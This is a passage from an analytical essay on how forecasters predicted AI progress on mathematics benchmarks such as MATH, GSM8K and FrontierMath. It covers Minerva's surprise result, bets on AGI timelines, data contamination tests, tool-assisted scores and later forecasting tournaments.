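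The misleading test on GPT-2 is a more plausible cause of error, at least among forecasters who read the paper closely. The test showed very little about large models, because a small model would probably have failed whether or not a large one could succeed. That was harder to see in September 2021, two months before Nye and colleagues published their comparison of models of several sizes. It is also unclear how many forecasters gave the test any weight. Lifland, who explained his forecasts in public, based his doubts about MATH on the difficulty of the problems.

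The same paper contained a second, less noticed misleading result. Hendrycks and colleagues added about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math StackExchange, a mathematics discussion website, to the exercises they used for extra training. A 0.3-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 6.0% with the added text and 6.2% without it. They concluded that their exercises were more useful than real-world mathematical text. The experiment doesn't support that, because they never tested the StackExchange text on its own and the difference is only about 10 problems. Minerva, which later broke the record on MATH, made its largest single gain from training on mathematical papers and web pages. The MATH paper had thus reported small negative results for two of Minerva's main ingredients.

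The paper also reported only seven model scores in its main table, and the largest GPT-3 had no room to write out its reasoning. Results from so few attempts are weak evidence of what a determined group could do, which should have made forecasts wider. It is less clear how much this should have raised the median, given PaLM's poor results.

Anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen, would explain why the 2022 median was only 5.8 points above the record at the time. But it is hard to distinguish anchoring from sensible caution here, because the published record barely moved until the last day of the forecast period. Anchoring also explains the forecasts for later years poorly, since the crowd expected the record to rise more than sevenfold by 2025.

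A stronger criticism is that the forecasts neglected base rates, since the fast gains on LAMBADA and SuperGLUE were already public. The MATH paper acknowledged this pattern but argued that its own benchmark was an exception, because accuracy on MATH was rising very slowly while large models were automatically solving most other text-based tasks. Forecasters who accepted this argument had a specific reason to set the base rate aside. But the evidence was a trend across four GPT-2 models, which was too weak to justify ignoring the earlier benchmarks altogether.

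No one has tested these explanations on the forecasters themselves. That would require their notes from September 2021, which few of them published. The available evidence fits the size-only explanation worst. It best fits a combination of too few systems tried and too little attention to earlier jumps, because both bear directly on how wide a forecast should be.

### The hindsight objection

Someone searching in hindsight for early suggestions of step-by-step reasoning would find them, along with plenty of enthusiasm for ideas that did not succeed. Reynolds and McDonell, for example, also proposed having GPT-3 criticize itself, staging lessons between a teacher and a student, and asking a fictional "Expert Generator" to choose the best person to answer a question. Nothing in their paper indicated that the sentence about splitting problems into steps would matter most.

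Specialists with better evidence did not foresee the effect either. Cobbe and colleagues had measured the fourfold difference, but their paper recommended verifiers. They even tried choosing the answer by a vote among the solutions that the verifier ranked highest. By October 2021, their paper contained most of the pieces, but they had not combined them in the way that later proved so effective. *NN Inner Monologue*, which emphasizes how early the hobbyists were, says that nobody predicted the technique and that people found it by experimenting after GPT-3's release.

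The earlier analysis of Metaculus questions, from July 2021, found weak evidence that forecasters were generally too optimistic. It covered 64 resolved questions, according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Contestants who looked at it the following month had no reason to raise their forecasts.

This is a good defense against the charge that forecasters should have predicted chain-of-thought prompting. It is a much weaker defense of a narrow forecast, because a forecaster only needed a probability that something would work. Suppose there were ten candidate improvements in 2021, and a skeptic gave each a 1% chance of producing a large jump by the deadline. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

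$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

A skeptic who was 99% sure that each of ten ideas would fail should still have expected a jump about one time in ten, if the ideas were independent. Assuming independence overstates the chance of a jump, since all ten would fail if no well-funded group took an interest in MATH. However, some ideas reinforce each other, as prompting and voting did, which raises the chance.

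### Allowing for an improvement without a name

A forecaster can represent this uncertainty with two scenarios. Let $w$ be the probability that some large improvement arrives before the deadline. The chance of a score above $x$ is then

$$P(\text{score} > x) = (1-w)\,P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{score} > x) + w\,P_{\text{jump}}(\text{score} > x).$$

One can model ordinary progress as a bell curve centered on the crowd's 12.7%, with a 5% chance of exceeding 20%. For a jump, one can treat every score from 20% to 80% as equally likely, since a forecaster who can't identify the improvement can't say much about its size.

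| Chance of a jump, $w$ | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of 50.3% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7% | 20% | effectively zero |
| 5% | 13.0% | 24% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 14.1% | 65% | 10% |

A 10% chance of a jump moves the median by about half a point and the 95th percentile by 30 points. The median hardly changes because outcomes near the middle of the distribution still come mostly from ordinary progress. A dashboard showing only medians would show almost no difference between the first and third rows, even though Minerva's result is practically impossible in one and has a 5% chance in the other.

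Under the logarithmic scoring rule, widening a forecast in this way, with 10% of the probability set aside, lowers the score in an ordinary year by only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. In a year like 2022, when the result was 50.3%, the wider forecast scores about 9.6 higher than the original, even if the ordinary scenario is a lognormal curve with the same median and 5% point, which has a longer upper tail. Widening raises the expected score if the true chance of a jump to around 50% is above roughly 1%. Hypermind's software did not allow forecasts made of two parts, so contestants could only have approximated this one with a single wide curve.

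The crowd's own forecast for 2025 offers one way to choose $w$. The crowd gave even odds of 52% or more by June 2025, 45 months after the contest closed. If it expected to get there through a single jump that was equally likely to come in any remaining month, the chance of the jump coming in the first nine months was

$$1 - 0.5^{9/45} \approx 13\%.$$

That is hard to reconcile with treating any score above 20% in June 2022 as extremely unlikely. The two forecasts are consistent only if the crowd expected many modest improvements to add up over four years. Some benchmarks improve that way, but in September 2021 MATH was six months old and its record still came from the paper that introduced it, so forecasters had no history of gradual improvement to extend.

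## Whether the scores measured what forecasters thought

A forecaster can get a benchmark score wrong by misjudging the models or the test. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about MATH, had bet money on slow progress before Google announced Minerva. He decided his mistake was mostly about the test.

### A bet against fast progress

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.) The events included a score above 90% on MATH, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could load and empty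 a dishwasher about as fast as a person.

Two people accepted bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500, with a deadline of 2030, which made sense only if he thought he had more than a 75% chance of winning.

Google published Minerva's score less than three months later. Barnett lowered his own chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even points at the odds he had offered. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, including its authors', but now he downloaded and read the problems. Many were what he called plug-and-chug exercises, in which the solver puts numbers into a familiar method and calculates. He also noticed that the 6.9% record came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, so the low score was unsurprising. He took Minerva's result mainly as evidence that MATH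 was easier than he had thought, rather than that language models were unexpectedly strong at mathematics, and moved his forecast for AGI by only a few years.

One of the people betting against Barnett argued instead that if a weak model had set the record, the better models of April 2022 could already do much more than anyone had measured, and Minerva's prompts and cleaner data had merely revealed it. He thought anyone who learned that existing models were better than they had thought should also expect more from the next ones. He offered to swap MATH for a harder dataset at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset and did not want to spend time looking for one.

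The experiments partly support this reply. OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% with four worked examples, so the GPT-2 record did understate what existing models could do. But PaLM scored only 8.8% with the same prompt, and Minerva's largest gain came from a month of further training, which did more than reveal what the model could already do. The difference between revealing ability and adding it matters less than it seems for a forecast with a deadline a year away, because Google already had PaLM and could start that training at any time.

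Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, while Minerva still held the MATH record, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23. Both paid early, so their concessions show what they had come to believe but don't establish that the terms had been met. They would probably have lost the 2026 bet anyway. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025, and models reached gold-medal standard at that summer's olympiad, so two of the bet's seven events had occurred.

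Before conceding, Barnett wrote a retrospective defending only the prediction about the dishwasher robot. He wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen that the others were poor.

### How easy the problems were

Barnett eventually estimated that about 80% of MATH was plug-and-chug. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, had stated that most of the problems can't be solved by a straightforward application of standard school mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, quotes that passage in its description of the benchmark. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though "plug-and-chug" has no exact definition and Barnett did not publish a count.

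Some of the problems are certainly routine. Drori and colleagues print one that asks for the greatest common factor of 84, 112 and 210, which is 14. Another defines $N(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$ and $O(x) = x^2$ and asks for $N(O(N(O(N(O(3))))))$. This is easier than it looks, because applying $O$ and then $N$ doubles any positive number, so the answer is 3 doubled three times, or 24.

Still, 80% is probably too high. Epoch AI counts 1,324 level 5 problems among the 5,000 in the test set, so even if every problem at levels 1 to 4 were routine, about a quarter of the level 5 problems would have to be routine too to reach 80%. The six university students who tried 20 problems scored between 8 and 18, and the lower scores would be odd if 16 of the 20 were routine, even at three minutes each. But Barnett's main point holds even if the figure is much lower. If only half the problems were routine, a model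 could score several times the crowd's 12.7% without being good at competition mathematics.

The difficulty of the test explains less of the forecasting error than he suggested, because the problems were the same in 2021 and 2022. A standard simple model of testing makes this clear. If $p$ is the share of problems a system solves, $a$ its ability and $d$ the difficulty of the test, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d.$$

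The log-odds on the left side were −2.60 for the old record of 6.9% and 0.01 for Minerva's 50.3%, so ability rose by 2.6 units whatever the value of $d$. Forecasters who overestimated the problems' difficulty could still see the starting score, which already reflected the true difficulty. Those who read the problems in 2021 and found them easy could also see that GPT-2, the best available system, had solved only about 15% of the easiest ones, at level 1.

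A single number for difficulty is crude, however, and Barnett's reading of the dataset is relevant here. If a thousand problems all depend on the same few skills, a model that acquires those skills starts solving the problems at about the same time, and its score jumps. Owain Evans made this point in the discussion of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), noting that learning to do two-digit arithmetic or elementary algebra reliably lets a model solve many new problems. A forecaster who knew this had a reason to allow for a jump, but not to expect it by a particular date.

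### Programs and calculators

A separate dispute concerns models that write and run programs. GPT-4 Code Interpreter is a version of GPT-4 that can write Python code, run it and read the output. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (2023) reports that it scored 69.7% on MATH, against 42.2% for plain GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Code Interpreter smashes maths benchmarks hits new SOTA* reports that two additions raised the score to 84.3%. The model checked each answer with more code and tried again if the check failed, and a majority vote gave extra weight to answers that passed.

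Dan Hendrycks, MATH's lead author, argued that tools like this defeat the purpose of the test. With a program to run, he wrote, "cleverness is rarely needed". For example, one MATH problem in Drori and colleagues' paper asks how many four-digit numbers are divisible by 11 and have digits that add up to 9. A four-digit number is divisible by 11 exactly when the sum of its first and third digits and the sum of its second and fourth differ by a multiple of 11. Here the two sums total 9, so their difference is odd and at most 9. The only multiple of 11 that small is 0, which is even, so there are no such numbers. A short program gets the same answer without this reasoning, by checking all 9,000 four-digit numbers.

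AIME problems are especially vulnerable to brute force because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program can often try every one. The contest bans calculators.

The 84.3% score with code is not comparable with the 6.9% record that GPT-2 set without it. Some readers objected that any real AI system will have a calculator, so a score without one is little evidence of what AI can do. That is a good reason to publish scores both with and without a calculator.

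Barnett and Besiroglu's bet explicitly ruled out calculators and programs, but the Hypermind contest's rules did not mention them. Steinhardt reprinted those rules, which left unclear cases to his judgment, in his July 2022 post *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. In the same post, he listed calculators among the ways to improve on Minerva and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if an industry lab published a paper focused on mathematics in the next year. He therefore seems to have assumed that calculators were allowed.

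Whether models could use calculators or run code did not affect the results for the first two dates. Minerva had no calculator, and OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-4 reached 69.6% by June 2023 without running code, almost the same as Code Interpreter's score before the two additions. The 84.3% score came in August, after the deadline, so counting it could change only the June 2024 result, raising the best score from at least 69.6% to at least 84.3%. Both are well above the crowd's forecast of 31%.

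The highest score claimed on MATH problems before Minerva, Drori and colleagues' 81.1% on a selection of 90, was also achieved with tools. In *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022), Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that their paper gave the neural network too much credit. Codex translated each question into Python, and SymPy, an algebra package built by people, then did the mathematics. Davis still called the translation very difficult and Codex's success at it remarkable.

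His most serious objection was that the second attempts seemed to depend on the answer key. The paper's description supports him, since the system adds another solved example to the prompt, up to about five, if the program "does not output the correct answer". These attempts raised the number of solved MATH problems from 65 to 73. A success rate of only 7% per try would produce the same gain if the system had five more tries at each of the 25 failures and stopped when an answer matched the key.

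This objection doesn't apply to the 65 problems (72.2%) that Codex solved on its first attempt. The sample excluded geometry problems and any with images. For the kinds of problems it included, the true first-attempt success rate is between about 62% and 80%, allowing only for sampling error. A system with tools could therefore probably have beaten 50.3% on the full benchmark before Minerva appeared, and counting such systems would have made the 2022 forecast look even worse.

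### New problems and altered ones

Memorized answers are a more serious worry. The problems in MATH come from public competitions, and a model that saw a problem and its solution in training may be able to repeat the answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva for memorization by searching its training text for the test problems and their solutions, and by changing problems to see whether it could still solve them. They found "little evidence" that memorization explained its performance.

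Minerva did rely heavily on remembered facts, such as square roots and trigonometric identities. A reader of Google's announcement noticed that one solution used $(n^2-1)/12$ for the variance of the first $n$ whole numbers without deriving it. Contest students also memorize formulas, which is different from knowing the answers to test problems.

Google was checking its own model, which is a weakness, although few outsiders could have searched the training data. Majority voting offers some independent evidence against memorization. A model reproducing a memorized solution should give much the same answer every time, so voting should add little to its score, but it added 16.7 points for the largest Minerva model.

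The most careful test of memorization used GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. They matched the new set, called GSM1k, to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers, and kept it private.

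The researchers also checked that the new problems were no harder than GSM8K's. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 of the new ones. GPT-2 and another model, which either predated GSM8K or were trained without its data, did about equally well on both sets.

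Scores on GSM1k were up to 8 points lower than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still got more than half of the new problems right.

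Leaked test questions seem to have caused only part of the drops. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or used benchmark scores to choose among versions of a model.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K questions and counted logical and arithmetic errors separately, because models make more arithmetic errors when the numbers are larger.

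| Test | Model | Loss compared with GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| New problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Worst models | 8 |
| New problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Phi-2 | 6 |
| Changed numbers, logic errors only | Gemma 2 2B | 6 |
| Changed numbers, logic errors only | Mistral 7B | 4 |
| Changed numbers, logic errors only | GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B | about 1 |
| Changed numbers, logic errors only | Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3 Mini | −2 (better on the altered version) |

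Two other papers from 2025 give more alarming figures, but neither figure is good evidence of how much of a score comes from memory. *DCR* (2025) estimates a contamination level of 36.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and reduces its GSM8K score by that proportion, from 59.5% to 38.0%. In effect, this assumes that more than a third of the model's correct answers do not count. If memory had supplied that many, changing the numbers in the problems should have lowered the model's score by far more than the single point in the table.

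*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deleted the question from each problem and found that models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, with GPT-4o at 36.6%. The paper takes this as a sign of memorization, which may be right in some cases, but readers could often guess the missing question too. For example, if the problem about Dean's toys ended after his mother's second gift, most people would work out how much money he had left.

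There is less evidence about MATH itself, and it is somewhat less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that generated versions of MATH problems with new numbers, and they interpret its results as a sign of substantial contamination, even in leading models. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changed problems so that they require harder skills than the originals, and found subtler forms of memorization than word-for-word recall. But part of the drop in scores on those versions reflects the added difficulty, so the whole drop can't be attributed to memorization.

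Current models have also solved problems too new to have been in their training data. Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. The problems were far harder than those in MATH. The mathematician Daniel Litt had already said, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that basically every frontier model had earned gold at the previous Olympiad. These results show that AI can now solve unfamiliar competition problems, but not how much Minerva had memorized in 2022.

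### What the corrections do to the forecasts

The two largest reductions from the GSM8K tests give a rough idea of how much memorization could matter. The table applies each one separately to the MATH records, subtracting 8 points in one case and 36.1% of the score in the other.

| Resolution date | Crowd's median | State of the art | Minus 8 points | Minus 36.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
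| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 61.6% | 44.5% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 86.8% | at least 60.6% |

Neither reduction comes from MATH or from the models that set these records, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Subtracting 8 points removes about a fifth of the 2022 miss, while the proportional cut, which is probably much too severe, removes about half. The proportional cut would also bring the 2025 result close to the top of the crowd's range of 40% to 60%, so anyone defending that forecast would have to argue that contamination was very heavy.

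Memorization can't plausibly explain the crowd's error in 2022. Even a score of 20% had seemed extremely unlikely to the crowd, and Minerva's score would fall that far only if 60% of its correct answers were memorized. Google's own checks found little sign of memorization. Barnett had good reason to think that scoring 50% on MATH took less mathematical talent than he had assumed. But forecasters in the contest had to predict only the score, and their median was 19 points too low even after the harsher cut to Minerva's score.

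## Whether later forecasts did better

Forecasts of the MATH record made in 2022 were much better. That July and August, Steinhardt, the Metaculus community and the forecasters on Hypermind each predicted the best score by June 30, 2023. All three medians were within six points of the actual score of 69.6%, whereas the 2021 crowd had expected 21% for the same date. Forecasts for later dates and for harder mathematics have a more mixed record. Most, but not all, of the large errors were still underestimates.

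### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt had underestimated progress in 2021, and in July 2022 he published his own forecasts so that they could be graded. He and his research group spent a one-hour meeting on them, starting by listing ways to improve on Minerva and guessing how many points each might add.

Some of the guesses had a calculation behind them. DeepMind had recently found that models like PaLM were too large for the amount of text they had trained on, and that a better-balanced model would do about as well as a PaLM-style model four times its size. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added about 7 points on MATH, so a fourfold increase would add

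$$7 \times \frac{\log 4}{\log 8.7} \approx 4.5$$

points, which Steinhardt put at about 4. Other guesses were intuition, such as 5 points for more mathematical training. If Google or another large organization made a serious attempt, he expected a gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. That put the median at 71%.

He then checked this against past progress. By his estimate, the record had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would bring it to 85.1%. On other benchmarks, a large early jump had usually given way to slower gains, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace:

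$$50.3 + 0.6 \times 12 \times 2.9 \approx 71\%.$$

The two methods agree almost exactly, but the 60% was a judgment call. Someone who already has 71% in mind may find 60% more reasonable than 40% or 80%. The monthly rate was also slightly too high. The rise had taken nearly 16 months, so the rate should be about 2.7 points a month, which lowers the result to 70%.

Next he allowed for a year with no major new language model or mathematics project. He counted six language models that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for large projects aimed specifically at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. The chance of neither would be 6% if the two were independent. He doubled it to 12% because a slow year for one would probably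 be slow for the other, and because the developers of a new language model might not test it on MATH.

His combined forecast had a median of 71%. Metaculus was at 74%, so he moved his median up to 73%. The final distribution gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%, which was wide enough to include both a year of almost no progress and a year with no slowdown.

| Forecast for June 30, 2023 | MATH score | Error against 69.6% |
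|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 3.4 points too high |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | 4.4 points too high |
| Hypermind, August 2022 | 64.1% | 5.5 points too low |
| No change from Minerva | 50.3% | 19.3 points too low |
| Same monthly gain as before | 85.1% | 15.5 points too high |

All three forecasts easily beat both mechanical rules, but the average of the two rules, 67.7%, was closer to the result than any of the forecasts. There is no record of anyone proposing that average beforehand, so it isn't a rival method, but it suggests that a good median for 2023 did not require much insight into language models.

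Steinhardt was also somewhat lucky that his median was within 3.4 points of the result. Interpolating between his published percentiles gives only about an 18% chance of that. He deserves more credit for the width of his forecast than for how close its median was. He judged Hypermind's MATH forecast better than his own, even though its median was further off, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

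The Metaculus crowd's forecasts did not get closer to the result as more information became available. The last forecast shown for 2023 on the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range, so the crowd had become slightly too optimistic about a benchmark that forecasters had badly underestimated the year before.

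### What produced the 2023 result

Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so in 2023 he could check whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. The record score came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. His estimate of where the improvement came from appears beside his original guesses.

| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 (points) | Estimate in 2023 (points) |
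|---|---|---|
| Choosing among samples better than by voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 (about 10 in a system that did not qualify) |
| More mathematical training | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A model better balanced between size and data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

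The estimates in the last column add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. They are much weaker evidence than the breakdown of Minerva's gains. Steinhardt was guessing, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, whereas Google had tested Minerva with and without most of the changes.

The 8 points for better reasoning came from fine-tuning that OpenAI did to get solutions in a consistent format that would be easy to split into steps, not to improve accuracy. Its researchers had the model write solutions to the MATH training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them for one pass. Steinhardt suspected that this also made the model more accurate, since a similar procedure had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. He had expected gains in reasoning, but mostly from better prompts rather than more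 training.

He found two main faults in his reasoning. He had considered larger models but forgotten that developers would also train them on more text. He had also assumed that a new system would keep all of Minerva's advantages, but OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He wrote that only one major improvement on his list, better selection among samples, had not happened, but by his own breakdown more mathematical training had not happened either.

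OpenAI had found a better way to choose among samples, which added about 10 points, but the system did not qualify because the method had used training data that the contest's rules did not allow. If it had qualified, the record would have been nearly 80%. Steinhardt's forecast would still have looked reasonable, with the result about two thirds of the way up his distribution. Metaculus's forecast would have been slightly too low instead of slightly too high, and Hypermind's error would have grown to about 15 points. Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of unclear cases, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy", but the rule against training on test problems dates from the original contest.

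### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts, debated them with each other, and then revised them. Among other things, they forecast the best MATH score in 2024.

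In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had reached or was about to reach. They had apparently not taken Minerva into account, and GPT-4 passed their 95th percentile a year early. The experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, but this may be weak evidence of better judgment, because Google published Minerva close to the first deadline and people who worked in AI were more likely to hear of it in time.

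By the final round, in about October, everyone had had time to revise their forecasts. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt had given in July. One participant cited the earlier failure, when the contest forecast 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The warning did not make later forecasts accurate. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

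| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The MATH result was a moderate surprise to the superforecasters and a mild one to the experts, whereas the 2021 crowd had thought the result on its own question practically impossible. The olympiad result surprised both groups more. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raise all four scores together, so the joint chance could be as high as the smallest number in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The joint chance for each group lies somewhere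 between these extremes, so the superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic, while the experts may have been only somewhat so.

The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, direct air capture removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the generalists in both fields, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The same pattern would appear if specialists simply tend to be optimistic about their own field.

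On average, individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For MATH, however, a prediction of no change would have been very inaccurate.

### Whether forecasters usually expect too little

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, but larger sets of questions don't show a general tendency to underestimate AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions out of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 and found no evidence of overall bias in either direction. The July 2021 analysis that Lifland had cited found, if anything, a weak tendency to expect too much progress, and a smaller set of 34 questions from 2019 and 2020 showed no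 bias.

Prieto found that the Metaculus community underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, errors that cancel out in the overall result. The differences between benchmarks and the other categories were statistically significant, except for economic indicators, where the difference was nearly significant. When a forecast was too high, it was often far too high. The true value was more likely to be in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

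Some of the overestimated quantities are only loosely connected to AI progress. One was the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was the number of new papers in a subfield over about six months, which may depend on conference deadlines. These overestimates do not fully offset the benchmark errors, since a forecaster could be right about models and wrong about conference deadlines. Still, they show that the community did not underestimate every AI-related quantity.

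Surveys of researchers show the same pattern as the benchmark results, with similar exceptions. In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra reviews two surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In the first, from 2016, experts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but they overestimated progress in game playing and robotics and underestimated progress in language. In the second, from mid-2022, experts thought it would be years before models could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

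### Forecasts for 2025

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems ranging from undergraduate to research level, was the obvious successor to MATH. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the best scores on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

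| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

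The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, even though the starting score was 2.0%, lower than the 6.9% from which the 2021 forecasters began. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score, and afterward it was around 10% above it. The overall median was accurate partly because these errors canceled out.

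o3 also misled at least one specialist. The author of Epoch AI's analysis had written in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought even 75% was not unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most of the graduate-level ones would score close to 75%. In hindsight, the author thought the levels were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, because it can sometimes guess the answer to a hard one from an informal argument. There was also a difference in measurement. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the survey used Epoch AI's, in which o3's best score was 18.7%.

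Respondents also overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. They argued, among other things, that companies were working hard on the benchmark and that scores often rise quickly after a slow start. The analysis found most of their arguments sound and could not fully explain why the score stopped at about 81%.

The respondents' uncertainty was about right on the benchmarks. On average, 81% of their 80% intervals contained the result. That is excellent for amateurs, but it is a test on only five questions, because all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same result. They did much worse on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, which only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained.

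The 421 respondents did not represent AI researchers in general. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines only after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better. This is some evidence that the respondents did not do well in 2025 simply because they always expect rapid progress, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

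### Open problems and olympiads in 2026

AI has since advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The panel's 339 experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 60%. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. In September 2026, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

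This looks like a clear underestimate, but the question is still open. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP paper, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% forecast will score very well even though AI solved one of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

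The scores for 2030 depend on how quickly the institute acts. If it accepts the solution by then, the squared error will be 0.63 for a forecast of 20.4% and 0.36 for Mayland's. The only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication to official recognition. A delay that long would last until 2033, so the question for 2030 would resolve as "no". Mayland's squared error would then be 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the more skeptical panelists, who would rank higher because they thought AI was less likely to solve the problem.

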